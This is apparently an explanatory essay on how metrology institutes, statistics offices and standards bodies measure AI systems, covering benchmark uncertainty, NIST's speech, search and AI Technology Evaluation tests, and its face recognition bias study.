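# Statistics Offices, Metrology Institutes and Standards Bodies as Public Evaluators of AI

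## What these public bodies do, and what it means to measure an AI system

Most industrial countries have three kinds of organisation that specialise in trustworthy measurement. A metrology institute is a national laboratory that keeps a country's reference standards for measurement and develops measurement methods. Examples are the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the United States, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) in Britain, the PTB in Germany and the LNE in France. A statistics office, such as the US Census Bureau or Britain's Office for National Statistics, produces official figures from surveys and administrative records. A standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or the British Standards Institution (BSI), is often a private organisation and brings experts together to agree on written technical standards. All three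 kinds now work on artificial intelligence (AI), where many published measurements come from the companies that build the systems.

The kilogram is a good example of what metrology institutes do. Until 2019 it was defined by a metal cylinder near Paris. The definition now rests on a fixed value of the Planck constant, so any institute with the right apparatus can produce its own kilogram, and the results differ slightly. *Key comparison of kilogram realizations* (Stock, Conceição and colleagues, 2026) describes how ten institutes measured these differences. Each determined the mass of one or two of its own 1 kg standards, and the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) then weighed them all against its working standards. To take part, an institute needed an uncertainty below 200 micrograms and a peer-reviewed account of its experiment. As a result, from 1 March 2026 laboratories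 subtract 12 micrograms from any mass value traceable to the old cylinder, according to BIPM's *Third Consensus Value of the Kilogram to be Implemented* (2025). The agreed value has an uncertainty of 20 micrograms, which is larger than the correction. The institutes do not yet agree well enough for each to issue its own kilogram, so they share a consensus value and continue to compare their results.

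A statistics office measures unemployment with a survey rather than a physical instrument. Its interviewers ask a sample of households who worked in a given week, who had recently looked for work and who could have started a job. The office counts people as unemployed if they had no job, had looked for one and were available to start. The unemployment rate is their number divided by the labour force, which is the employed plus the unemployed. An unemployed person who stops looking is no longer counted in either number, so the rate can fall without anybody finding a job. This way of counting is a convention, and much of the office's skill lies in keeping it and the sample consistent from month to month.

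BSI's standard for the British three-pin plug is a different sort of product: a document that a committee agreed on. It sets the dimensions of the pins and requires a fuse, and a manufacturer who follows it knows the plug will fit the sockets.

English uses "standard" both for a written specification and for a physical reference, such as a 1 kg mass. French calls the first a *norme* and the second an *étalon*, according to a note under *measurement standard* in the official vocabulary of metrology, which the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) edits. The difference matters for AI because committees can write a *norme* about AI testing long before anybody has an *étalon* to test against.

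### Four concepts, on a physical quantity and on a benchmark

JCGM's entry *measurement uncertainty* defines the term as a number that describes the spread of values one can attribute to a quantity, given the available information. Part of it comes from repeating the measurement, and part from judgement about errors that repetition would not reveal, such as a flaw in the reference weight. The 20 micrograms on the kilogram are a measurement uncertainty.

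A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. If the questions are a random sample of all the possible questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points, and a 95% interval runs from roughly 77.5% to 82.5%. A score of 80% reported alone leaves out that range, as well as errors that more questions would not reduce, such as those caused by mistakes in the answer key, the wording of the prompt, or a scoring program that misreads answers. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024 and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. NIST has since written statistical guidance on the problem.

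Traceability is an unbroken, documented chain of comparisons from a result to an agreed reference, with each link adding to the uncertainty. For example, a shop's scale is checked against test weights, the weights against a calibration laboratory's standards, and those standards against a national kilogram. Under NIST's traceability policy, other organisations are responsible for establishing the chain behind their own results. JCGM warns in its entry *metrological traceability* that a traceable result may still contain mistakes or be too uncertain for its purpose.

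A careful evaluator can record which version of a benchmark produced a score, with which prompts and which scoring program. JCGM would call this document traceability, meaning the history of an item, and distinguishes it from metrological traceability, which requires a reference that the result can be traced to. A benchmark score usually lacks such a reference. However, JCGM's definition allows the reference to be a measurement procedure, as long as the procedure includes a unit, so one institute's closely specified test could in principle serve as the reference.

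Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property people say it measures. The question rarely comes up when a bathroom scale is used to measure mass, but the same scale is a poor measure of how fat a muscular person is, even if it weighs them accurately. The question comes up constantly with AI. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. The exam uses numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a high score would not predict how a language model handles larger numbers.

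Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested this point by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. One of these, BBQ, is meant to detect social bias. A typical item mentions that Maria and John go to the gym together and asks who is strong; the right answer is that one cannot tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Model rankings on BBQ accuracy resembled rankings on reasoning benchmarks more than rankings on other bias benchmarks, by a margin of 0.15 in average correlation (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Benchmarks that shared a scoring format also tended to rank models alike, and this effect was about twice as strong as the effect of sharing a subject.

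Conformity assessment means checking, by testing, inspection or certification, that a product or process meets stated requirements. For example, an inspector puts a test weight on a shop's scale and passes the scale if the reading falls within the permitted error. Similarly, a rule for AI might require 90% accuracy on a named test. If a system scores 91%, give or take two points, the measurement can't settle whether it meets the requirement, so someone has to decide in advance whether the maker or the public bears the risk of a wrong decision. Passing also doesn't show that the requirement was sensible.

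### Whether metrology applies to AI

*Metrology for AI* (Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2019) made an early and concrete case that it does. It argued that benchmarks are measuring instruments, and that in other sciences nobody reports a measurement without the instrument's characteristics. Its example was WS353, 353 word pairs that 13 to 16 people had rated for similarity from 0 to 10. Researchers scored a program by how well its ranking of the pairs matched the average human ranking. The raters disagreed a good deal, with a typical standard deviation of 1.7 points per pair.

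Four published systems had scored 0.739, 0.784, 0.810 and 0.841 on this test, which seemed to show steady improvement. Welty and colleagues scored each system against each rater separately. A single system's results varied so much from rater to rater that no two systems differed significantly. The researchers then collected two new sets of ratings. On the second new set, the best of the four systems scored only 0.670, lower than the worst had scored on the original set.

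The conclusion that the instrument cannot distinguish the four systems is probably too strong. The published p-values are consistent with a test that treats each system's 13 scores as an independent sample, although the same 13 people scored every system. A paired test would be more sensitive, and the order of the four systems stayed the same in both repetitions. The other lesson, that a score means little apart from the particular group of raters that produced it, is better supported.

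Repeatability (the same result under the same conditions), stated uncertainty and comparison between laboratories can therefore be applied to AI fairly easily. Two institutes can run the same model on the same items and investigate why their scores differ, much as the mass laboratories do. This is far from routine. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes current methods of AI risk assessment as generally lacking standardisation, repeatability and precision.

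Metrologists are moving towards AI. Many AI systems sort things into classes, which are not quantities. JCGM (2023) gave such "nominal properties" their own chapter in the draft fourth edition of the vocabulary. A workshop on AI in November 2025 concluded that uncertainty matters in classification tasks too, and that metrology and AI need a shared terminology, according to the minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026). According to the same minutes, JCGM's two working groups could not agree on a new definition of measurement uncertainty and kept the old one in the draft.

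AI capability has no unit of measurement. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, gives four reasons why AI differs from length or temperature. It has many attributes, some of them ill-defined; systems change with further training; capability can be observed only indirectly, through performance on tasks; and performance varies with context. A deeper difficulty is that AI systems may have no consistent ranking. Mass can be measured on a single scale because if A is heavier than B and B is heavier than C, A is also heavier than C. But one model may beat another at law and lose to it at programming, in which case, Perrier points out, a single linear scale of capability might not exist. Some properties of an AI system, such as its training time or electricity use, do have proper units, but these are rarely what a regulator wants to know.

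Researchers have built single scales anyway. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a way to place many models and benchmarks on one scale. It draws on item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, works this way. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that the index is fixed at 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5, much as the Celsius scale is fixed by the freezing and boiling points of water. As with Celsius, scores can be compared by difference but not by ratio, so a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130.

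An arbitrary scale is enough for some purposes. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) uses a scale with "an arbitrary origin and unit" to build a price index for AI services, and neither choice affects the index. Such a scale is less satisfactory as a public reference if its reference points are AI models. Water freezes at the same temperature in every laboratory, but a developer can alter a model or withdraw it from service, and outsiders can then no longer run new tests on the original. A model with downloadable weights does stay fixed, but it soon falls far behind the systems that need measuring.

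Another approach expresses ability in a familiar unit, the time people need to complete a task. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, uses this unit to estimate the longest task a model can complete at a given success rate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) contrasts this with Epoch's index, which is not tied to a familiar unit and so can combine many more benchmarks but is harder to interpret. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, welcome the use of human hours but do not regard them as a valid common scale for different mental tasks.

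Romero and colleagues propose 18 separate scales, each of which sets the level of a question at −log_B(p), where p is the share of the world's population that would answer it correctly. With B equal to 10, a question that one person in a hundred can answer sits at level 2. They argue that older units were also set by agreement, since the metre began as a chosen fraction of the distance from the pole to the equator. The main weakness is in estimating p. Nobody has tested a sample of the whole world, so they ask a language model to extrapolate from the groups that have sat the tests, which makes the scales depend on the kind of system they are meant to measure. The scales also can't assign a finite level to tasks no human can do, because p is then zero and the logarithm of zero is not a finite number.

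The dispute is over whether agreement can create a scale where no natural order exists. Desai and colleagues' results suggest that a single score is defensible, if crude, for capability but not for safety. Rankings on reasoning benchmarks correlated about as strongly with rankings on knowledge benchmarks as they did with each other, as one would expect if a single general ability lay behind most capability scores. But benchmarks for a given safety property, such as bias or the refusal of harmful requests, often correlated weakly or even negatively with one another.

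### Four questions, and the independence to answer them

"Evaluating AI" can mean answering any of four questions, and each calls for different evidence:

- **How well does a system perform?** A metrology institute can answer with a controlled test on data the developers have not seen.
- **Is it dangerous?** This takes knowledge of the danger, for instance of cyberattacks or pathogens, and a judgement about what people would do with the system. It arises most sharply for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.
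- **Does it meet a rule?** Somebody must first write the rule in a form that can decide a case, which is the standards bodies' work, and somebody else must carry out the conformity assessment.
- **How widely do people use it?** No test of the system will tell. A statistics office has to ask households and firms.

An answer to one question is a poor guide to another. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), several of them from NPL, make a similar point about methods in *Reality Check*: a benchmark can show how often a system answers accurately, but whether AI assistants improve the quality of work should be studied where people use them.

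A public body's findings about an AI system are worth more than a company's only if the body is free to report unwelcome ones. In *How National Metrology Institutes build confidence in AI*, a forerunner of NPL's position paper, Duncan claims this freedom for the institutes, saying that as "arm's length or government bodies" they can work across competing firms without self-interest. Duncan works at NPL, so this is an institute's description of itself, and it addresses independence from industry more fully than independence from ministers.

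A body's actual independence has several parts, and it may have some without the others. The law may give its head a fixed term and limit the grounds for dismissal, or a minister may be able to replace the head right after the body publishes an unwelcome figure. Control over publication matters as much. A statistics office that announces its release dates long in advance cannot easily delay an unwelcome figure. A laboratory that needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model may have to negotiate what it can publish.

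Money can come from the legislature, from ministry contracts or from fees paid by the firms under test, and each source brings its own kind of pressure. A shortage of money also does damage, even when nobody intends it. According to the JCGM minutes, metrology institutes face funding restrictions, and their staff increasingly have to justify the hours they spend on the international guides. Finally, these bodies differ in their distance from ministers and from industry. NIST is part of the US Commerce Department. Standards bodies are further from government, but their committees depend on experts employed by the affected companies, so the people with the necessary knowledge often have a conflict of interest.

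Comparing nine cases, two of them from outside AI, shows how such bodies have fared in practice. Four points matter in each: which of these protections the body had, whether its staff had the skills to build the measurement and understand what they were measuring, what happened when someone with a stake in the result disputed it, and what the body can do with frontier models. Work on frontier models requires access, computing power and people whom AI companies also want to hire.

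## NIST's blind tests of speech, search and vision systems

NIST has run public tests of speech recognition since 1987, and it still uses a method that grew out of a funding crisis. The AI boom of the late 1970s had collapsed, and American sponsors had lost patience. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, recall that Charles Wayne, a programme manager at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, revived funding in the mid-1980s by putting evaluation first. They think no other kind of programme could have won funding in America at the time.

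*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) traces modern benchmarking back to the common task framework, which DARPA adopted in the late 1980s. In this framework, the sponsor replaces a broad aim, such as a machine that understands speech, with one concrete problem, and all the research groups work on it with the same data and the same scoring method. DARPA paid for much of the research and NIST ran the tests. Many researchers disliked being told what to work on and then being tested on it repeatedly.

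### How a campaign runs

Suppose the task is to transcribe telephone calls. A campaign then goes roughly like this:

1. NIST consults the researchers, settles on a task and a metric, and publishes both in an evaluation plan along with the scoring software.
2. It releases training data, from which the systems learn, and a practice test with answers.
3. It keeps the real test recordings back. These are sequestered data, so nobody can train a system on them.
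4. On a set date, participants either receive the recordings without the transcripts and send in their systems' output, or hand over their software for NIST to run.
5. NIST scores every entry with the same program and checks which differences are statistically significant.
6. It publishes the scores under the participants' names.
7. The next round uses new recordings and often a harder task.

In step 4, NIST either collects the participants' output or runs their software itself. Collecting output costs little, but the participants then hold the test data, so NIST can use it blind only once. Running the software keeps the data hidden for another round, but NIST must pay for computers and engineers. NIST has done both for the same vision problem, spotting activities in surveillance video. In 2021 it ran participants' software on hidden data for a leaderboard, whereas under NIST's *Draft ActEV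 SRL Eval Plan 2024* (2024), participants run their systems on their own hardware and submit the output. In its face recognition tests, NIST runs the developers' software.

Scores can also leak information about hidden data. A team that submits a hundred variants and keeps the best one has partly fitted its system to the quirks of the test. *The NIST CTS Speaker Recognition Challenge* (2022) describes how NIST guarded against this by splitting the recordings into a "Progress" set, whose leaderboard changed after every submission, and a "Test" set, whose leaderboard it updated only occasionally.

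### Speech recognition

For speech, the traditional metric is the word error rate. A person transcribes the recording carefully, and a program lines up the system's output with this reference and counts the words the system got wrong (substitutions, S), left out (deletions, D) and added (insertions, I). If the reference has N words, then

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a speaker says "the bank will cut its interest rates again on Friday" and the system writes "the bank will cut interest rates a gain on Friday". The system dropped "its", replaced "again" with "gain" and added "a". Three errors in ten spoken words give a word error rate of 30%. All words count equally, so writing "tank" for "bank" counts the same as writing "a" for "the". A system that adds enough words can score above 100%.

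In March 2000 NIST tested five research groups on English telephone conversations containing 42,993 words. The main results in NIST (2000), in per cent, were as follows (the columns don't always add up exactly because of rounding):

| Entry | Substituted | Deleted | Inserted | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge University | 15.2 | 7.7 | 2.5 | 25.4 |
| AT&T (corrected) | 18.3 | 8.2 | 2.5 | 29.0 |
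| BBN (corrected) | 17.8 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 29.1 |
| Dragon's 1998 system | 19.2 | 7.3 | 3.6 | 30.0 |
| SRI | 19.5 | 6.9 | 3.7 | 30.2 |
| Mississippi State University | 32.7 | 12.5 | 4.0 | 49.1 |

NIST also combined several systems' transcripts into one, which brought the error down slightly further, to 25.1%.

The word "corrected" in the table refers to two entries that had bugs. The day after the first results came out, NIST relabelled BBN's entry as faulty. Five days later it added repaired runs from BBN and AT&T. It kept the faulty scores available, though not in the summary table, and listed each change in a release history, which is a decent way to handle a participant's complaint. The repaired runs were probably less blind than the originals because NIST had already published scores.

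NIST checked whether small differences between systems were statistically significant. In its 1998 test on broadcast news, IBM had the lowest error rate, 13.5%, but the differences between IBM, Cambridge and the French laboratory LIMSI were not significant, according to *Measurements in Support of Research Accomplishments*, a NIST account of the programme. Most of the modern benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed had no such check. NIST also considered how much computing each result needed. The best system took about 2,000 hours to transcribe one hour of news. In a separate contest for systems that took less than ten hours, the error rate was 16.1%, so a 200-fold reduction in time raised the error rate by less than three percentage points.

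The recordings from the telephone test of 2000 became available to researchers, who used the part taken from a collection called Switchboard as a benchmark for two decades, though less carefully than in the original test. Developers announced that they had matched human transcribers, at error rates between 5.1% and 5.9%. *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (Faria, Janin and colleagues, 2022) re-examined these scores. The record was then 4.3%, and the researchers who set it had admitted that most of the test speakers also appeared in their training data and that they had tuned the system on the test itself.

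Faria and colleagues, who work at a speech technology company, had a linguist check the reference transcripts. Most of the corrections were needed because a script supplied with the test had expanded every contraction, so that "I'm" became "I am" whatever the speaker had said. With the corrected transcripts and some changes to the scoring, the measured error rate for the record-holding system's output fell from 4.6% to 2.3%. Transcript errors hardly mattered when systems got a quarter of the words wrong, but by 2022 they and the scoring rules accounted for about half of the best system's measured errors.

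Amazon's commercial service had a lower error rate than Microsoft's under the original scoring (8.3% against 8.6%), but a higher one after the changes (5.0% against 4.5%). The order reversed mostly because Faria and colleagues stopped counting murmurs such as "uh-huh". Whether those count as words is a matter of convention, like the definition of unemployment.

### Text search and the pooling of documents

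Search systems pose a different problem, because nobody can write the answer key in advance. NIST has run the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) since 1992. Participants receive a large collection of documents and a set of topics, each describing what a user wants to know. Their systems return a ranked list of documents for each topic, and a human assessor then decides which documents are relevant.

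Judging a million documents for each of 50 topics would take 50 million decisions, or about 200 working years for one person at half a minute each. TREC uses a shortcut called pooling. Suppose 40 systems take part. For each topic, NIST takes the top 100 documents from each system's list and removes the duplicates, which might leave 1,500. Assessors judge only this pool, and the scoring program treats every other document as irrelevant. This reduces the work to 75,000 decisions, or about 625 hours. The answers also can't leak, because no one has produced them when the systems run.

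The usual score is average precision. Suppose the assessors find three relevant documents, A, B and C, and a system ranks A first and B fourth but leaves out C. Precision is 1 at A, because the only document ranked so far is relevant, and 0.5 at B, because two of the first four are. C counts as zero, so the score is (1 + 0.5 + 0) / 3 = 0.5. The mean of these scores over all topics is the system's mean average precision.

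Pooling works against systems that search in a new way. Suppose a later system finds a fourth relevant document, D, which none of the original systems ranked highly. The new system puts D first, A second and B fifth. Since nobody judged D, the program counts it as irrelevant and awards (1/2 + 2/5 + 0) / 3 = 0.3, so the new system appears worse than the old one. If an assessor had judged D relevant, the new system would have scored 0.65 and the old one 0.375. This problem is greatest when researchers reuse an old collection to test a new kind of technology, for instance when they test systems that match meaning on a pool built from the results of keyword systems.

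One can estimate this bias by removing the documents that only one participant contributed and scoring that participant again, as if it had not contributed to the pool. Justin Zobel did this with early TREC data in 1998. The comparisons between systems changed little, although Zobel concluded that the assessors had probably never seen many of the relevant documents. TREC scores from that period are therefore more reliable for ranking systems than for measuring what share of the relevant documents each one found.

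In 1998 NIST combined its speech and search tests by having systems search about 100 hours of broadcast news for stories on 23 topics. A University of Massachusetts group reached a mean average precision of 0.567 on perfect transcripts and 0.508 on a speech recogniser's output. *Measurements in Support of Research Accomplishments* calls it surprising how slowly search got worse as the word error rate rose. Transcription errors hindered people looking for news stories much less than the word error rate suggested.

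### Did the campaigns drive progress?

Error rates fell during the campaigns, but no single series of scores covers the whole period. The best system in a 1995 pilot on radio business news got 27% of the words wrong, twice the 1998 figure for broadcast news, but the recordings differed. Sponsors also moved to harder material whenever systems improved. After 2002, NIST's speech tests went on to Mandarin and Arabic and then concentrated on meetings, according to NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation*.

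Dragon entered its 1998 system in the telephone test of 2000, allowing a rare comparison of old and new systems on identical material. Only Cambridge's new system was clearly better, with Dragon's making nearly a fifth more errors. The new entries from AT&T, BBN and SRI were about as good as Dragon's old system.

People in the field mostly credit the campaigns with helping the technology improve. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025) calls NIST "instrumental" in the speech research of the 2000s, and *Academic competitions* (2023) says TREC boosted the development of search engines. In a 2010 study of TREC's economic effects for NIST, RTI International attributed about a third of the improvement in web search between 1999 and 2009 to TREC. Such estimates depend on guesses about how search would have developed without TREC, and computers and data were also improving.

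The strongest arguments for the campaigns concern funding and data. If Church and Hestness are right about Wayne, there would have been much less American research to measure without the campaigns. The campaigns also gave small groups recordings and relevance judgements that few could have afforded. Church and Hestness report that evaluation sections were unusual in papers in the early 1990s but standard ten years later. They complain that, as a result, publication has come to depend on little besides numbers.

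Some campaigns failed. In topic detection and tracking, systems had to find all the news stories on a topic, which NIST defined as a "seminal event or activity" with everything directly related to it. The limits of a topic such as an election are hard to define. Messina, formerly of NIST, and Avrin and Ribeiro, of the French metrology institute LNE, blame vague concepts and excessive ambition for the series ending early. They also compared eight campaigns by the two institutes with 36 ordinary benchmarks. The campaigns were closer to real life, but the benchmarks were easier to reproduce exactly and score automatically. The researchers think this is because campaigns are often one-off tests that suit a particular sponsor.

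### ARIA and measurement trees

All these scores describe a system's output. NIST launched a programme called ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) on 28 May 2024 to also study what happens when people use a system. Its pilot gave chatbots everyday tasks, such as planning meals or discussing television series without revealing the plot. The television task represents any situation in which a system has to keep information confidential.

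ARIA collects evidence in three ways. Testers put set questions to the system, "red teamers" try to make it misbehave, and ordinary people use it and then fill in a survey. The resulting benchmark scores, lists of successful attacks and survey answers are difficult to combine. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing so with a "measurement tree". The raw data are the leaves, and the overall result is at the top. Each branching point in between represents a concept, such as resistance to attack, and has a stated rule for summarising what is below it.

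Their simplest example has four data points: 1, 3, 2 and 2. If the first two fall under one concept and the last two under another, averaging throughout gives 2 for each concept and 2 overall. Taking the maximum instead gives 3 and 2 for the concepts and 3 overall. Grouping matters as much as the rule. If the 1 is alone under one concept and the other three numbers are under the other, averaging gives about 1.7 overall. An ordinary index involves the same choices, but they are easier to overlook.

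Two trees of the same shape can be compared point by point. One system ranks above another only if it does at least as well at every point, so many pairs of systems cannot be ranked. This fits Perrier's observation that AI capability may not form a single scale, but it will disappoint a buyer who wants to know which chatbot is safer. Greenberg and colleagues consider the trees better suited to describing a system than to comparing systems until someone works out how to attach uncertainties. They also hope the trees will discourage developers from gaming the score. That seems doubtful, because developers can see from a published tree exactly which numbers to improve.

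ARIA's attention to users addresses a weakness of benchmarks, but it makes tests harder to repeat. Another laboratory can't recruit the same red teamers in the same frame of mind as easily as it can rerun a set of questions. A survey straight after a session also records impressions and misses harms that take weeks to appear, such as growing dependence on a chatbot's advice.

### The AI Technology Evaluation

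In July 2026 NIST returned to the older method with the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a permanent testbed with sequestered data. NIST (2026) describes two ways to take part. A "data provider" supplies a task and a dataset that nobody else can access, and learns how leading models perform on it. A "model provider" submits a model and learns how it compares with others. Anyone who accepts the rules can apply, though in the early phases NIST chooses datasets by how easy and useful they would be to add. It tests models in order of arrival, as capacity allows, and plans to grow from three tests to hundreds.

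One stated purpose is for NIST to act as a neutral third party. It can plausibly do so among competing firms, but it is less independent of the White House. After an executive order of 29 September 2026, NIST began changing its communications, "as directed", to use the term "super intelligence". The order doesn't change any scores, but keeping terminology consistent is a large part of a metrology institute's work.

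All three opening tasks involve images. In mid-August 2026, NIST's *AITE Test Results* contained scores for only one system, an unnamed "Example Model 1". The *AITE Overview* describes it as an open model released in autumn 2025. The scores come with 95% intervals, which NIST calculates by repeatedly resampling the test items.

**Quantum science.** Quantum dots are tiny semiconductor structures that can trap single electrons, and tuning them takes expert judgement. For each of 641 small images of measurements, the model gives the probabilities that the image shows no dot, a single dot or a double dot. The score is the mean squared error, so lower is better. The example model got 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30). This is worse than a program that ignores the images and always gives each option a probability of one third, which would score at most 0.22 under the formula in NIST's test specification (2026).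 The example model may still have recognised something, because a model that is always completely certain and right 60% of the time would also score about 0.27. Overconfidence worsens the score heavily, which is sensible if a machine is going to act on the answer.

**Genomics.** The model sees an image of DNA sequencing data and a list of supposed variants, and has to decide whether all of them are correct. The test has 10,000 such items, from difficult regions of the genome. NIST's genomics specification (2026) averages the rates of the two possible errors, so lower is better and random guessing gives 0.5. The example model scored 0.561 (0.549 to 0.572), which is worse than guessing and, with so many items, very unlikely to be bad luck. The model may misread the images in a consistent way, or something may be wrong with the prompt or the labels. NIST has posted the score without an explanation.

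**Public safety.** The model looks at three frames from a scripted video and decides whether they show an emergency. NIST's public safety specification (2026) assumes that emergencies occur in 1% of cases and makes a false alarm 20 times as costly as a missed emergency. The final score is

miss rate + 1,980 × false alarm rate

where 1,980 is 20 × 0.99 / 0.01. A system that never raises the alarm scores 1. So does one that catches every emergency but raises a false alarm in one out of 1,980 uneventful clips. A dispatcher with thousands of cameras might accept those weights, but someone trapped in a burning building would not. They are a judgement about what matters, and NIST has built it into the metric.

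The example model scored 0.069 (0.031 to 0.104), but NIST's results page doesn't specify whether this is the final score from the formula or the raw cost, which the specification defines as the figure before rescaling. If it is the final score, the model did very well. With only 3,000 clips, a single false alarm would have added at least 0.66, so the model must have raised none and missed about 7% of the emergencies. If it is the raw cost, the model did about seven times worse than a system that never raises the alarm, which would get 0.01. As a metrology institute, NIST should add a line saying which figure it reported.

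### How well the method suits current models

AITE tests only what volunteers submit. NIST can download and run an open model, and the example model was open. For a closed model, NIST depends on the developer, who has little reason to enter a system that might do badly under the company's name. This was less of a problem in the campaigns of the 1990s because many participants relied on DARPA funding, which required them to take part in the tests.

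NIST would also have difficulty getting access to the models. To keep its test data fully hidden, it would have to run the model on its own machines, so the developer would have to hand over the weights of its most valuable product. In its *FAQs*, NIST promises to protect submitted models as "controlled unclassified information", a US government category for sensitive material. That may reassure a university more than a company whose model cost billions to build. NIST could instead send the test images to the developer's servers, but the developer could then, in principle, keep them. NIST would have to rely on a contract to prevent this, whereas it used to rely on physical security.

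The tasks are also narrow. This mattered less when speech recognisers only recognised speech. A general-purpose model does thousands of things, and now often works for hours with software tools, while AITE shows it at most a few images and scores one answer. NIST warns in the same FAQs that the results shouldn't be expected to carry over to new data and tasks. The results also don't show whether a model is dangerous, which is a question for CAISI, the separate unit within NIST that tests frontier models. AITE could work well for a hospital or laboratory that wants to know which model reads its own kind of image best.

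Fresh hidden data are expensive, and become more so as models improve, because the labels have to come from people or instruments that are better than the model. AITE handles this well by having the data providers bear much of the cost in return for measurements. Two of the first three tests also use labels based on more than human opinion. The genomic labels are based on several sequencing technologies, and the quantum labels come from an algorithm that applies known physics, with four experts checking the results.

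A greater worry is that tests now go out of date too quickly for a yearly campaign to keep up. The Switchboard recordings had lasted twenty years. But by October 2026 *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares commercial models, listed as "legacy" both a test based on a 2025 mathematics competition and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields. AITE accepts models continuously and plans to add harder tasks as the models improve, but its road map gives no dates for its later phases, which depend on "capacity and levels of engagement".

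## Face recognition tests and the dispute over unequal error rates

NIST's new testbed still has to attract volunteers, but its face recognition tests have drawn them for years. Companies that sell to border agencies and police forces enter because their customers look at the results. A developer sends NIST a compiled program, which NIST can run without seeing the source code. The hidden test data are photographs that American government agencies took for visas, border crossings and arrests. Developers agree in advance that NIST may publish the results under their names, so they can't withhold a bad score.

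### False matches, false non-matches and the threshold

Face recognition software converts each photograph into a list of numbers, then compares two lists and calculates a similarity score. The operator chooses a threshold, and the software treats any pair that scores at or above it as a match. A false match occurs when photographs of two different people reach the threshold. A false non-match occurs when two photographs of the same person fall short of it. The rates are

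false match rate = different-person pairs at or above the threshold / all different-person pairs

false non-match rate = same-person pairs below the threshold / all same-person pairs

A higher threshold lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate, so either figure means little without the other.

In a one-to-one comparison, such as at a passport gate, the software checks whether a traveller is the person in the passport. A false non-match delays the traveller, who can usually try again, while a false match lets an impostor through. In a one-to-many search, the software compares a photograph of an unknown person with a database and returns the closest candidates. A false match in such a search can make an innocent person a suspect.

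Suppose a gate has a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 for group A and 1 in 1,000 for group B, and 10,000 impostors from each group try to get through with somebody else's passport. On average, the gate admits 0.1 impostors from group A and 10 from group B. The ratio between the two rates would still be 100 if they were 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100,000, but the gate would then admit an average of only 0.1 impostors from group B. The ratio between groups is therefore a poor guide to how many errors to expect.

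Searching a larger database produces more false matches. A program that compared one photograph with 19 million others at a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 would produce 190 false matches on average. A police search therefore needs a much stricter threshold than a gate, or someone to review the candidates.

### The 2019 study

Two MIT studies had shown that commercial programs often misjudged the sex of Black women. Guessing someone's sex from one photograph is a different task from comparing two faces, but many people cited the studies as evidence that face recognition was biased. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested face recognition itself for such bias. For NIST, they ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images were mugshots and photographs from visas, border crossings and applications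 for immigration benefits.

False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, whereas false non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. In the one-to-one tests, false match rates were generally highest for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for people born in Eastern Europe. Women's rates were two to five times as high as men's. Children and old people had higher rates than middle-aged adults. Only the mugshots came with a record of race, and among them rates were highest for American Indians and also raised for African Americans and Asians. For the other collections, the researchers used country of birth instead and included only 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

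The mugshots show why a general claim about accuracy can mislead. Black people had more false matches than white people, but they also had the fewest false non-matches of any group. In the border crossing photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had more false non-matches. Grother and colleagues attribute the contrast to image quality, because police take mugshots with a set-up designed for all skin tones, while border officers work in a hurry.

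Their most useful decision on method was to use the same threshold for every group. Many academic studies had set a separate threshold for each group so that the false match rates were equal, and then compared the false non-match rates. That approach hides most of the problem, because nearly all real systems apply one threshold to everybody.

Some algorithms showed little difference between groups. Several from Chinese developers had low false match rates on East Asian faces, in some cases lower than on white faces. This suggests that the training photographs matter, but Grother and colleagues did not investigate causes. In one-to-many searches, they detected no difference in false positives for some algorithms, including one from the French company Idemia. They also named algorithms with stable rates from NEC, Aware, Toshiba, Tevian and Real Networks, and one of NEC's was by many measures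 the most accurate they had tested. According to NIST's announcement, which Price (2019) reproduced in *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition*, the one-to-many test used 1.6 million FBI mugshots, and many other algorithms produced more false positives for African American women. Developers could evidently avoid large differences between groups, and buyers could find out which products had done so.

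### How Washington used the findings

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) said the study was confirmation from government scientists that the technology was biased, and called on federal agencies to stop using it. Bennie Thompson, the Democratic chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, said it showed that the systems were even less reliable and more biased than people had feared. The Security Industry Association (2020), whose members sell the technology, concluded instead that face recognition worked "far more effectively" across racial groups than critics had widely reported. It complained that people had drawn misleading conclusions from a highly technical document.

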